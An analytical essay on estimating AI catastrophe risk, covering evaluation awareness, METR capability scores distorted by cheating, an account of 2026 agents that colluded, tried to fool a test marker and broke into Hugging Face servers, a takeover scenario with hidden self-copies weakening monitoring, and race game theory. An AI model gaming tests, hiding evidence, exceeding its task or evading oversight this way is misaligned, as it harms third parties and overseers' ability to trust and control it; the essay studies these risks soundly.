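Now suppose that a misaligned system would recognise the test and behave well until it was over, so that it passed 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 19%, and the developer has learned almost nothing. (All these numbers are invented.)

| How a misaligned system behaves in the test | Its chance of passing | Probability of misalignment after a pass | After a fail |
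|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't recognise the test | 30% | 7% | 78% |
| It recognises the test and usually behaves | 90% | 19% | 33% |
| It takes more care to pass than an aligned system would | 99% | 21% | 5% |

In the last row, a pass is slight evidence of misalignment and a fail is evidence of alignment, because aligned systems have nothing to hide and so take less care to pass. This conclusion is right only for someone who has reason to believe that misaligned systems pass more often than aligned ones. Without such a reason, a pass should lower the estimated probability of misalignment at least a little.

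A developer rarely knows which row applies. If she thinks the first two are equally likely, misaligned systems pass 60% of the time on average, and after a pass the probability that her system is misaligned is about 14%. More tests of the same sort would mostly weed out misaligned systems that don't recognise them. She could learn more by finding out whether systems recognise the test.

The same problem affects attempts to repair a system. Say a company changes its training to make a model less deceptive, and afterwards its staff notice less deception. Karnofsky points out that the model may have become more honest, better at deceiving, or better at judging when it would get caught. He thinks even the last could be useful if the company audited enough of the model's real work to keep the chance of getting caught high. But it would give no protection when nobody could punish the model afterwards.

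### Do models recognise tests?

Researchers can measure evaluation awareness by mixing records of tests with records of ordinary use and asking a model which are which. They should count false alarms as well as correctly identified tests, since a model that calls everything a test will catch every test. A model that recognises a test may not act differently because of it. To check whether it does, researchers can give the model the same task twice, once with a hint that it is a test and once without, and compare what it does.

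Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and more often exploit loopholes in the tests. In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and observed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about the test environment (METR, 2026). OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

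The most detailed evidence comes from ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test that OpenAI ran in July 2026 and that ended in an attack on another company. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied about 1,300 records of AI agents, which are copies of a model that work through a task by themselves. The records included the agents' written reasoning. The agents had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym and had formed a theory of how the test was marked. At least 20% expressed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and in every case examined the aim was to fool the automatic marker. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, 97 appeared to want information about the marker or access to it. Another AI model classified these agents, and Wijk and colleagues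 didn't have time to check its work carefully.

The agents wrongly believed that the marker would read their records to see whether they had cheated. They could apparently have got full marks within hours, but they spent days trying to deceive an examiner that didn't exist. A model can therefore change its behaviour a great deal because it has misunderstood a test, so the result is hard to interpret even for someone who knows that the model recognised the test.

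A model's behaviour can also depend on the setting it runs in. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI reported that its models' tendency to break into computer systems can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the software and instructions of the ordinary ChatGPT product. A test in one setting can therefore be a poor guide to behaviour in another. If a model misbehaved in 10% of runs in a research setting and 0.1% in the product, a hundred tests of the product would have about a 90% chance of finding no misbehaviour.

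### The limits of capability scores

Testing what a model can do should be easier than testing what it is inclined to do, but capability tests have had problems too. METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In January 2026, METR expanded its test set from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that would take a person at least eight hours, to 31 (METR, 2026). That is still a small number for measuring models that succeed at many of these long tasks.

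By June, METR had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. The model exploited faults in the tests or used methods that the instructions ruled out. METR got three incompatible results, depending on how it counted the cheating.

| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
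| By leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Estimate far outside the range METR considers reliable |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because excluding attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the long tasks, the tasks that could have shown the limit of the model's ability.

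The first and last answers can both be useful, because they measure different things. A customer who wants a program written properly should look at the first. Someone worried about a system escaping control has reason to look at the last, since such a system wouldn't follow the rules either. But a model may cheat on a task it could have done honestly, so the first answer can understate its skill. The last can overstate it, because finding a fault in a test may be much easier than doing 270 hours of work.

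METR considers none of the three robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion is reasonable, but it relies on evidence from outside the measurement, some of it supplied by the model's developer. METR adds that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

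Even a perfectly accurate capability score would not measure risk. Touzet and colleagues describe such scores as inputs to a risk model, which should estimate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Similarly, how many burglaries someone commits depends not only on how quickly they can pick a lock, but also on whether they want to steal, which houses they can reach and who is watching.

### The attack on Hugging Face

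On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which they have to break into pieces of software using one specified weakness in each. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into in the specified way, so many agents had an impossible task.

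OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, largely hoping to learn how the test was marked. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained complete control of at least one. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also broke into real systems during tests.

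Wijk and colleagues found that agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and that some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, and none did. The agents seldom showed interest in deceiving people, as opposed to automatic checks.

These findings have limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and couldn't run new experiments on the research model that accounted for about 95% of the activity. The material was far too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Sol made errors they didn't notice for some time, and they say they can't rule out that it lied to them.

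Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI also excluded the questions that matter most for predicting the future: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

Carlsmith's six premises are a convenient way to see how far the incident reaches. The assessments in the table are judgements about the evidence.

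| Carlsmith's premise | What the incident adds |
|---|---|
| 1. People can build systems that plan and outperform the best humans | Some support. The agents planned and carried out an attack over several days, though this doesn't show that they surpass the best human hackers |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | Very little, since the incentives were already obvious |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than tempting but dangerous ones | Some support. OpenAI did not want this behaviour and got it anyway, but mostly in a research model it never intended to release |
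| 4. Deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | Support for the behaviour, in a test. None for damage on that scale |
| 5. This grows into permanent disempowerment | Nothing direct. Hugging Face locked the agents out within days |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | Nothing |

### A worried reading and a sceptical one

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gives a worried interpretation of the incident in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). She had expected to find a few agents stealing answers. Instead, hundreds were cooperating on projects that outlasted any one of them, and some gave up their own chance of success to get information for the group. Six months earlier, a typical known case of cheating was a single agent editing the tests its program had to pass. Compared with those earlier cases, she writes, the incident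 feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

Cotra thinks that after another jump of this size, agents could try to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company, and that they will probably be able to do this within six months. The secret copies might then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the copies could come to control the development of later systems, which governments and armies would by then depend on. She also fears that the agents would have hidden their actions better if they had been trying to fool people instead of an automatic marker, so the next warning may be less clear.

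The comparison with six months ago is informative, but nobody has a scale for measuring "50% of the way", and the second half might be much harder than the first. Some of the apparent jump may also come from better evidence. Investigators rarely get a thousand unredacted records, and earlier incidents might have looked worse with that much access. The incident also provides no evidence about several later steps in Cotra's path to takeover, including governments' dependence on AI.

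The sceptical reading is that the agents were completing a task too zealously in a badly designed test. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI hadn't known it was hacking. It quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. The test conditions were also unusual. Many tasks were impossible, some agents ran for days, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that safeguards were reduced. One reader of Cotra's post asked why OpenAI hadn't used machines with no internet connection, which suggests that the incident was mainly a result of poor security.

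The later investigation contradicts the claim that the agents didn't know what they were doing, at least if their written reasoning accurately reflects their thinking. Their willingness to sacrifice their own results is also hard to explain as simple devotion to a task. A researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included cooperating with other agents in certain cases. That could be an innocent explanation for their behavior, but nobody has tested it.

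The rest of the sceptical reading may well be true, but it is less reassuring than it seems. Carlsmith argues that access and control are useful for almost any goal, so a system may seek them without malice, just to finish an ordinary task. An agent that breaks into a company to pass a test is a small example of this. The sceptic has a stronger point about frequency. If this happens only when tasks are impossible and safeguards are weak, companies can avoid those conditions.

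The events before the attack are some evidence about how well companies respond to smaller failures. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents caused a failure in one of OpenAI's internal systems, and the security team investigated. OpenAI paused a number of tests, replaced the system and erased the messages that agents had been leaving there. It restarted its experiments on 7 July, and by the next day agents were exchanging messages again. Axios reports that OpenAI now concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. So people did respond to the smaller failure, but their response didn't work. After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its work on new models. We don't yet know whether it will learn more from the attack than it did from the first failure.

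### Three levels of claim

People who argue about the incident often mix up three claims that need very different evidence. The first is that agents cooperated without permission and attacked a company. This mechanism has been observed, and records, server logs and the victim's own account support it. The second is that more capable agents will do the same in ordinary use and hide it better. This is an extrapolation, and it needs evidence about how the behaviour changes with capability, training and setting. The third is that people will permanently lose control or die out. This is a claim about an existential outcome, and it needs an account of why nobody would manage to stop the process or recover from it.

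In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist on separating the steps of a path to catastrophe, because evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole path. They point out that even an unprecedented global disaster wouldn't necessarily kill everyone, since people live in many places and circumstances and some could adapt. Anyone who argues that a path ends in extinction has to explain why nobody would survive, and anyone who argues that it ends in permanent disempowerment has to explain why people couldn't later take back the decisions they had handed over.

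The mechanism observed in the compromise of 41 servers is evidence about Carlsmith's earlier premises, whether or not the later ones are true. It doesn't demonstrate that humanity will lose control, but sceptics can't dismiss it on the grounds that humanity is still in control.

It also helps to write down, before a test, what each result would mean, because afterwards almost any result can seem to fit what a person already believed. A developer in the second row of the test table sees a 94% chance of a pass, which would lower her estimate from 20% to 19%, and a 6% chance of a fail, which would raise it to 33%. Weighted by their chances, the two results average out to about 20%, as they should. If she would become more worried after either result, she has made a mistake, and if neither would change her estimate much, she should look for a better test.

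We could compare the two readings of the Hugging Face attack by giving similar agents only tasks that can be done honestly. If the original agents were only desperate to finish impossible tasks, these agents should mostly stop breaking rules. If the agents have acquired a more general habit of cooperating against their supervisors, much of the misbehaviour should remain. Someone who holds either view could say before the test how much remaining misbehaviour would change her mind.

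METR made a commitment of this sort in its June post on GPT-5.6 Sol. It took the model's fairly open cheating as a reassuring sign that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies, and warned that seeing much less misbehaviour in future models could make it more concerned. These positions are consistent because METR counted the visible faults as good news about detection, rather than finding both more faults and fewer faults alarming for the same reason.

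Some evidence against this reassurance soon emerged. OpenAI later disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. On 26 June, the date of METR's post, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems, and the security investigation began only after the failure on 4 July. The incident doesn't refute what METR wrote, which was about more catastrophic tendencies, but it is a reason to rely less on the inference that because OpenAI caught the open cheating, it would catch the rest. When a later model cheats less, METR expects that ordinary testing before release won't show whether the model has improved or has learned to avoid the monitors, and that outsiders will need deep access to the company's internal systems to find out.

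## Reasoning about companies and governments that react to one another

The company or a government decides whether outsiders get that access and how long a developer tests a model before using it. The risk from AI therefore depends partly on choices nobody has made yet, and the people making them consider what the others are likely to do.

### The missing baseline

There is no clear baseline for how risky AI would be without precautions, partly because companies make their systems controllable in order to sell them. A baseline would be useful, since a risk can look small only because of precautions that somebody still has to pay for. Global warming has such a baseline even though people cause it. One power company's emissions barely affect its own business, so climate scientists can describe a world in which nobody tries to limit emissions.

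For AI, "the risk without mitigation" could mean the risk if developers did no work on control, which no company would choose. It could also mean the risk if they did only the control work that helps sell their products, or the risk if governments passed no new laws. These risks might differ enormously, and people who state a P(doom) rarely say which one they mean.

Commercial motives don't address every risk, though. A car buyer pays for good brakes because she will be in the car. But an AI system that escaped human control would mostly harm people who had never bought it, and its developer would bear only a small part of the damage. Competition can therefore produce a lot of work on reliability and too little on preventing catastrophe. The size of the shortfall depends on what each developer expects the others to do.

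### A game with two developers

Suppose two equally able developers are competing to build a powerful system, and each can be careful or rush. Winning is worth 100 and losing is worth 0. A catastrophe costs each of them $C$. The risk of catastrophe is 5% if both are careful, 15% if one rushes, and 25% if both do. When there is no catastrophe, a developer who rushes against a careful rival wins 80% of the time, and two who behave alike each win half the time. (All these numbers are invented.)

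A developer's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe times its expected winnings, minus the chance of catastrophe times $C$.

| The developer's choice | If the rival is careful | If the rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | $0.95 \times 50 - 0.05C = 47.5 - 0.05C$ | $0.85 \times 20 - 0.15C = 17 - 0.15C$ |
| Rush | $0.85 \times 80 - 0.15C = 68 - 0.15C$ | $0.75 \times 50 - 0.25C = 37.5 - 0.25C$ |

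In both columns, rushing adds 20.5 to a developer's expected winnings and $0.10C$ to its expected cost. A developer therefore does better by rushing when $C$ is below 205 and by being careful when $C$ is above 205, whatever its rival does. When $C$ is 100, for example, both developers rush and get 12.5 each, although they would each get 42.5 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

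A $C$ of 205 is not extreme. Someone with that value would choose a gamble between winning and catastrophe over losing if the chance of winning was at least about two in three. Most people presumably think human extinction is far worse than that. But a developer that agrees with them may still rush because it thinks the risks are lower. If it thinks each of the three risks is a tenth of the figure given here, the threshold for being careful rises from 205 to 2,905. Two developers with a $C$ of 1,000 will then be careful if they accept the figures and rush if they think the figures are ten times too high. If the figures are right, the risk is 5% when both are careful and 25% when both rush.

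An analyst estimating the risk therefore has to estimate what the developers believe about the risk, which is itself in dispute. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that both are sceptics, which would put the risk at 25%, and a 40% chance that both are worried, which would put it at 5%, her overall figure should be 17%. It would be more useful to report the 25% and the 5% separately, with the behaviour that each assumes.

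Beliefs about the prize matter just as much. If rushing against a careful rival wins only 60% of the time instead of 80%, the threshold falls from 205 to 35. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that nations should expect to gain somewhat less from racing than they usually do, partly because a race makes it more likely that no human ends up in control of the result.

If the risk when both developers rush is 20% instead of 25%, they face a different kind of game. Care is still the better reply to a careful rival when $C$ is above 205, but it is the better reply to a rushing rival only when $C$ is above 460. Between those values, each developer wants to do whatever the other does, so either both being careful or both rushing can persist. To both be careful, each needs to trust that the other will be.

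*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. If leaders think losing control would be bad enough, each state does best to pause whatever the other does. If they think it would be less bad, a pause may depend on the states trusting each other, and when the two are nearly level, fear of being overtaken tends to produce a race. In some cases the leading state pauses while the weaker one races to catch up. Roussel and colleagues think people increasingly see losing control as a worse outcome, and cite open letters and polls, including one in which 64% of Americans said superintelligence should wait until it is demonstrably safe. But the decisions in this model belong to presidents and chief executives, and letters and polls are weak evidence of what they believe.

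### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race, which allows any number $n$ of teams. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, then chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus $s$, and the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

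A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1-e$ if another team succeeds, where $e$ is enmity. With an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity plays the same role as $C$ in the game with two developers. An enmity of 0.5 corresponds to a $C$ of 100, and an enmity of about a third to a $C$ of 205.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All teams choose the same $s$, and each wins with probability $1/n$. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of watching another team win is worth $se$. But the cut also adds $\varepsilon$ to the chance of ruining a victory the team would have had anyway, which costs $\varepsilon/n$. The teams stop cutting when the gain and the cost are equal:

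$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

The risk of disaster is $1-\mu/(en)$, or zero if $\mu$ is at least $en$. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies these formulas with $\mu = 2$, so the largest possible gap in capability is twice what a team gains by dropping all its precautions.

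| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk in this table, as most people would expect. Surprisingly, information raises it too. A team that knows nothing about capabilities can judge a cut in safety only by its average effect. Once capabilities are public, a leader with a rival close behind knows that a small cut could decide the race. A leader far ahead can take full precautions, but this reduces the overall risk by less than the close races increase it.

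These percentages are not forecasts. They are high partly because Armstrong and colleagues assume that a winner with no precautions always causes a disaster. Some of the patterns in the table also have exceptions. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and $\mu$ at 0.5, the risk is lower with full information (67%) than when each team knows only its own capability (78%). And if $\mu$ is 5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team rarely beats four others. But less enmity and a larger role for skill (a higher $\mu$) reduce the risk in all three information cases.

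The assumption that precautions only slow a team down is doubtful for the same reason the baseline was hard to define. A commenter in the forum discussion *ai arms race* suggested that teams might have to be safe in some respects to be effective at all. The teams also choose only once and can't respond to what the others do.

The result on information depends on that last assumption. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and disaster is possible only while the more capable firm's capabilities are ahead of that knowledge. Both firms race if the danger is low and keep pace with safety knowledge if it is high, while in between either pattern can persist. Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain in this model, because a firm that secretly speeds up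 can build a large lead before its rival responds. AI companies respond to each other from month to month, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's conclusion that openness helps. But a company that believes it is a few weeks from a decisive lead may make a single choice for the time remaining, and then the older result applies.

Their model also shows how much danger profit-seeking firms might accept. In its simplest version, with a constant yearly risk $\lambda$ while the firms race, they are better off pacing together than racing together only if

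$$\lambda > (1-g)\,k$$

where $k$ is the rate at which profits grow when both race, and $g$ is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of racing speed. If profits would grow by 10% a year and safety advances half as fast as the racing firms, the threshold is 5% a year. At 4% a year, which is about one chance in three over a decade, the firms would prefer to race even if they could make a binding agreement not to. The reason is that they count a disaster only as the end of their own profits. Firms that cared about other people's losses would pace sooner.

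*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model with two players, also takes the speed of safety progress as given. In reality, companies and governments choose how much to spend on safety.

### Forecasts that change what they describe

A forecast can prevent what it predicts. Suppose both developers in the first game rush whenever the latest respected forecast of catastrophe is below 10%, and take care when it is 10% or more. No published forecast can then be correct, because any number below 10% causes a race in which the true risk is 25%, and any number of 10% or more makes the true risk 5%.

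This happens only because the developers respond so abruptly. If the risk fell steadily from 25%, by one point for every point in the published forecast, then a forecast of 12.5% would be right even after everyone had read it. But a forecaster can't find that number without knowing how strongly people will react. Their reaction can also hurt her track record. If she warns of a 25% risk, and the developers then take care and nothing happens, her critics will probably call her an alarmist.

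Talk of a race has the opposite effect. In the version of the game that depends on trust, a developer with a $C$ of 300 should be careful if it thinks its rival is less than about 54% likely to rush. If a newspaper report raises its estimate from 40% to 60%, it should rush. Its rival will notice and rush too, the risk will rise from 5% to 20%, and the report will look accurate even if the rival had never intended to race. When $C$ is below 205, the same report makes no difference because both developers are already rushing.

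True information can also help people or AIs do harm, which Bostrom calls an information hazard. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had read the research paper describing their test and used it to guess how the test was marked. Anyone who publishes a detailed threat model for an AI-assisted pathogen has to consider whether it could help someone make one.

Defenders need information too, so secrecy isn't always best. While testing its own security in the autumn of 2026, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's programmers had fixed the fault in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they released a new version only after OpenAI told them. It is easy to decide whom to tell about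 a software flaw, because the software has an owner who can repair it. It is much less clear whom to tell about a new way to make AI systems more capable.

### When nobody knows the sign

Informed people disagree about whether some actions raise or lower the risk. Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson, who argue for more research on strategy, quote Bostrom's remark that for many key parameters "we are radically uncertain even about their sign". They give the example of approaching policymakers, which could make a government less willing to take existential risk seriously if done the wrong way.

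A pause by the leading developer is harder to assess because it can let a more dangerous rival win. In the first game, one developer taking care while the other rushes lowers the risk from 25% to 15%, because the risk depends only on how many rush. Suppose instead that the risk depends on who wins and whether the winner rushed. It is 5% if the winner took care, 15% if the leader rushed and won, and 35% if the rival rushed and won. If both rush and each wins half the time, the risk is still 25%. But if only the leader takes care, the rival wins 80% of the time and the risk rises to 29%. If the two were equally dangerous when rushing, at 25% each, the leader's care would lower the risk to 21%.

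So whether racing increases or reduces the risk depends on whether the rival really is more reckless. The most defensible argument for racing is that the rival is more reckless, but each developer can believe this about the other.

American limits on China's access to advanced chips raise the same difficulty. They may widen the American lead, which would give American companies more room for precautions, but they may also convince China's leaders that they are in a race they must win. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that a state that becomes confident it is losing might respond in extreme ways, possibly with nuclear weapons. On that view, it is safer if neither side knows who is ahead. More research might settle some of these questions, but politics is hard to predict even with a good theory of it.

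### The pauses and agreements of 2026

Some of what AI companies did and wrote in 2026 closely matches a simple race. In February, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves similarly when capabilities are public, taking more care the further ahead it is. In July, senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement, quoted in Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

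The pauses that followed are harder to reconcile with it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again after a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access. That pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

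Anthropic then delayed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that no safety incident prompted the delay. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company wanted better safeguards first. He announced the delay 11 days after the company's shares began trading.

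In the two-developer game, a company with a $C$ below 205 would never stop alone, and one with a $C$ above 205 would be careful even if the other company wasn't. Neither case fits the actual companies, which stopped alone for a few weeks and also asked for laws to bind everyone. One explanation is that the pauses set the companies back less than they seem to. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which makes up for some of the delay. OpenAI had good reasons of its own to stop agents from breaking out, since it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its systems. The game also treats each company as a single player, whereas Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios article, describes staff at OpenAI and Anthropic who want to stop training new models entirely.

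Fudenberg and Koh's model can more easily account for this behaviour, since its leader may stop and wait for safety to catch up. But a model that allows both racing and waiting is compatible with almost anything firms do over a few weeks. A long pause while a rival visibly overtook it would be much better evidence that a company puts safety before winning. Amodei has said Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied by January. If it does so after a competitor releases a stronger model, the simple race model will look considerably less plausible.

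On 12 September, Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for companies to coordinate a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. On 29 September, the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, each company still does better by breaking such a promise. But if each would rather hold back as long as the others do, a public promise might be enough to get them started. By the end of November, the accord had led to no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan.

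In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei asked Congress for compulsory audits and for government power to block training or releases. A player in a prisoner's dilemma should want something like this, because a penalty for rushing can make care the best reply. When $C$ is 100, rushing is better than care by 10.5, so a penalty above 10.5, or about a tenth of the value of winning, would be enough if it were sure to be imposed. If regulators caught only half of those who rushed, the penalty would have to be above 21.

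David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, has a less flattering explanation. He calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies want rules whose fixed costs would ruin smaller competitors. Large companies would ask for regulation under either explanation, so the request alone doesn't show which is right. Amodei also proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may be used to develop the next one. This is weak evidence against Sacks's explanation, because the wait would mostly restrain companies at the frontier, including Amodei's own, though a leading company might also want it to preserve its lead.

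The race models assume that players can cooperate if they want to, but competition law may not allow it. Subscribers to AI products sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September, claiming that the agreement to slow down was illegal. Huamani reports that the subscribers don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to enable the talks.

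Governments have been more cautious than the companies. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes plans to exchange model-testing methods and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. When the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

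None of this requires either country to slow its AI development, so they can do it while racing. Even bitter rivals gain from avoiding an accidental war. At the same meeting, Donald Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days earlier, his government had tightened restrictions on remote access to advanced chips. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. The incident channel may still matter later, because in a game that depends on trust, it helps to have an easy way to show that you aren't rushing.

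### Working through a proposal

These models can't predict what a particular company will do, but we can use their method to check advice. We start by listing the actors who could affect the outcome. For each one, we write down what it could realistically do and what it believes about the danger, its own position and the others' intentions. We then work out its best reply to the proposal, and the others' replies to that. Finally, we change the beliefs one at a time and see whether the advice still holds.

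The main actors in Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days are the American developers it would bind, the officials who would enforce it, and the Chinese developers it wouldn't reach. An American developer that thinks the danger is exaggerated will be tempted to use its new model secretly, since that use happens inside the company. The rule therefore needs inspectors with access to internal systems, and Amodei's plan includes them.

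A Chinese developer's best response to a 90-day wait in America depends on how far behind it is. If it is two years behind, the wait won't let it win, so the advice to wait holds whether or not it would agree to wait too. If it is two months behind, the wait could give it the lead, and the advice holds only if it can be trusted to slow down as well. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making advanced chips, but its AI models could be much closer. So an analyst should find out how long the American lead is before arguing about whether Chinese developers would keep a promise.

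## Choosing what to do when the probability stays wide

A government may have to accept or reject a proposal like Amodei's before anyone can say how likely a catastrophe is. It can still choose sensibly when the best choice doesn't depend much on the probability. For example, it makes sense to bring a light raincoat on a walk whether the chance of rain is 20% or 60%.

### Four rules and one table

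Suppose a government can do nothing about AI risk, restrict AI development heavily, or let development continue while it monitors companies and prepares to step in. The table gives the loss from each option, on a scale where an unchecked catastrophe costs 100. (The numbers are invented.)

| Option | Loss if the danger is unreal | Loss if the danger is real | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 60 |
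| Restrict heavily | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Monitor and prepare | 3 | 43 | 3 |

Restriction costs 30 units whether or not the danger is real, and if it is real, 10 units of damage still occur. Monitoring costs only 3 units, but if the danger is real, 40 units of damage occur because the government acts later.

The usual method is to take a best guess at the probability $p$ that the danger is real and choose the option with the lowest expected loss. That loss is $100p$ for doing nothing, $30+10p$ for restriction and $3+40p$ for monitoring. Monitoring has the lowest expected loss whenever $p$ is between 5% and 90%, so two officials whose best guesses are 6% and 60% would both choose it.

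An official who finds any single number arbitrary might still give a range, say 1% to 20%. Her expected loss is then 1 to 20 for doing nothing, 30.1 to 32 for restriction and 3.4 to 11 for monitoring. She can rule out restriction, which is the worst option throughout the range. She still has to choose between the other two, because doing nothing is better below 5% and monitoring is better above it. A cautious approach is to compare them at 20%, where monitoring is better because its expected loss is 11, against 20 for doing nothing. But this gives all the weight to the top of the range, so it matters a lot why she chose 20%.

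The worst-case rule ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst loss is smallest. Here it picks restriction, whose worst loss is 40, compared with 43 for monitoring. By choosing restriction over monitoring, the government loses 3 less if the danger is real and 27 more if it isn't. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), which is about the models economists use for climate policy, calls the decisions this rule produces "often too conservative".

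Another rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between what you lost and the least you could have lost had you known the truth. Monitoring's regret is never more than 3, so it is easily the best option under this rule. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies this rule to 100 models of the climate and economy. The researchers found the best policy for each model, averaging over the uncertain quantities inside it, and then looked for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across the models.

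A drawback of the regret rule is that adding an option the government won't take can change which of the other options it should take. Suppose there is a drastic fourth option, with a loss of 90 if the danger is unreal and 0 if it is real. The rule rejects this option because its largest regret is 90. But the smallest possible loss from a real danger is now 0 instead of 40, so the largest regret becomes 43 for monitoring and 40 for restriction, and under the rule the government should now restrict.

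### How much is lost by waiting

The numbers in the table are based on the assumption that monitoring costs almost nothing and works nearly as well as restriction, so anyone who accepts them has more or less accepted monitoring as the policy. The most important number is the 43, because it depends on how much damage happens before the government steps in.

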